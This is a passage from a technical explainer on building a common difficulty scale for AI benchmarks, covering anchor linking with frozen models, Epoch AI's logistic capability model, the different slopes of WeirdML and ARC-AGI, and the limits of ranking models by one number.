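If every link errs in the same direction, as might happen with leaked anchors, the error after nine links is 18 points. It is therefore better to link each new set directly to the oldest set that the same frozen models can still measure. Ten sets linked directly to the first would each have an error of about 2 points, regardless of how many sets came in between.

### Epoch AI's common scale

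Epoch AI has applied this idea to whole benchmarks, treating each as if it were one large question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used the values of C, D and α that best fitted those scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both of their benchmarks, or if a longer chain of shared benchmarks connects them. Ho and colleagues left out any model with three or fewer benchmark scores.

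The formula leaves the zero point and the unit of the scale open. For example, adding the same number to every C and D changes none of the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues fixed both with one benchmark, WinoGrande. Epoch AI's current index, which covers 41 benchmarks, instead uses two frozen models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The slopes matter when choosing tasks for a link. Epoch AI gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Between 140 and 150 on the capability scale, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models in that range better, but WeirdML remains informative over a much wider range. A keeper who expects rapid progress would want some tasks with steep slopes and some with shallow ones.

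Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. So if a keeper links two sets using only one company's models, and the new set has more programming, the new set may look easier than it is for other models. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also probably too high, because few models do well on them yet. Ho and colleagues used average scores for most of their work because results on individual questions were often unavailable, so splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence.

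*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, anchors its scale more carefully. It first fits ten well-covered benchmarks, then holds them fixed while adding the rest, so that a new benchmark with only a few scores can't distort the scale that connects old models to new ones. Even so, its predictions of individual scores are typically off by 0.449 on the scale of ln(P/(1 − P)), or about 11 percentage points for a model that scores around 50%.

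The order of the models is more dependable than the exact distances between them. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to a separate collection of results from AI agents and compared its ranking of 74 models with Epoch AI's. The rank correlation was 0.84, which is good agreement for two different mixtures of benchmarks, but it wouldn't help a keeper decide whether a new set is 3 points harder than the last one. The keeper can make a better comparison because it has the results on every task and can run the same frozen models on both sets under the same procedure.
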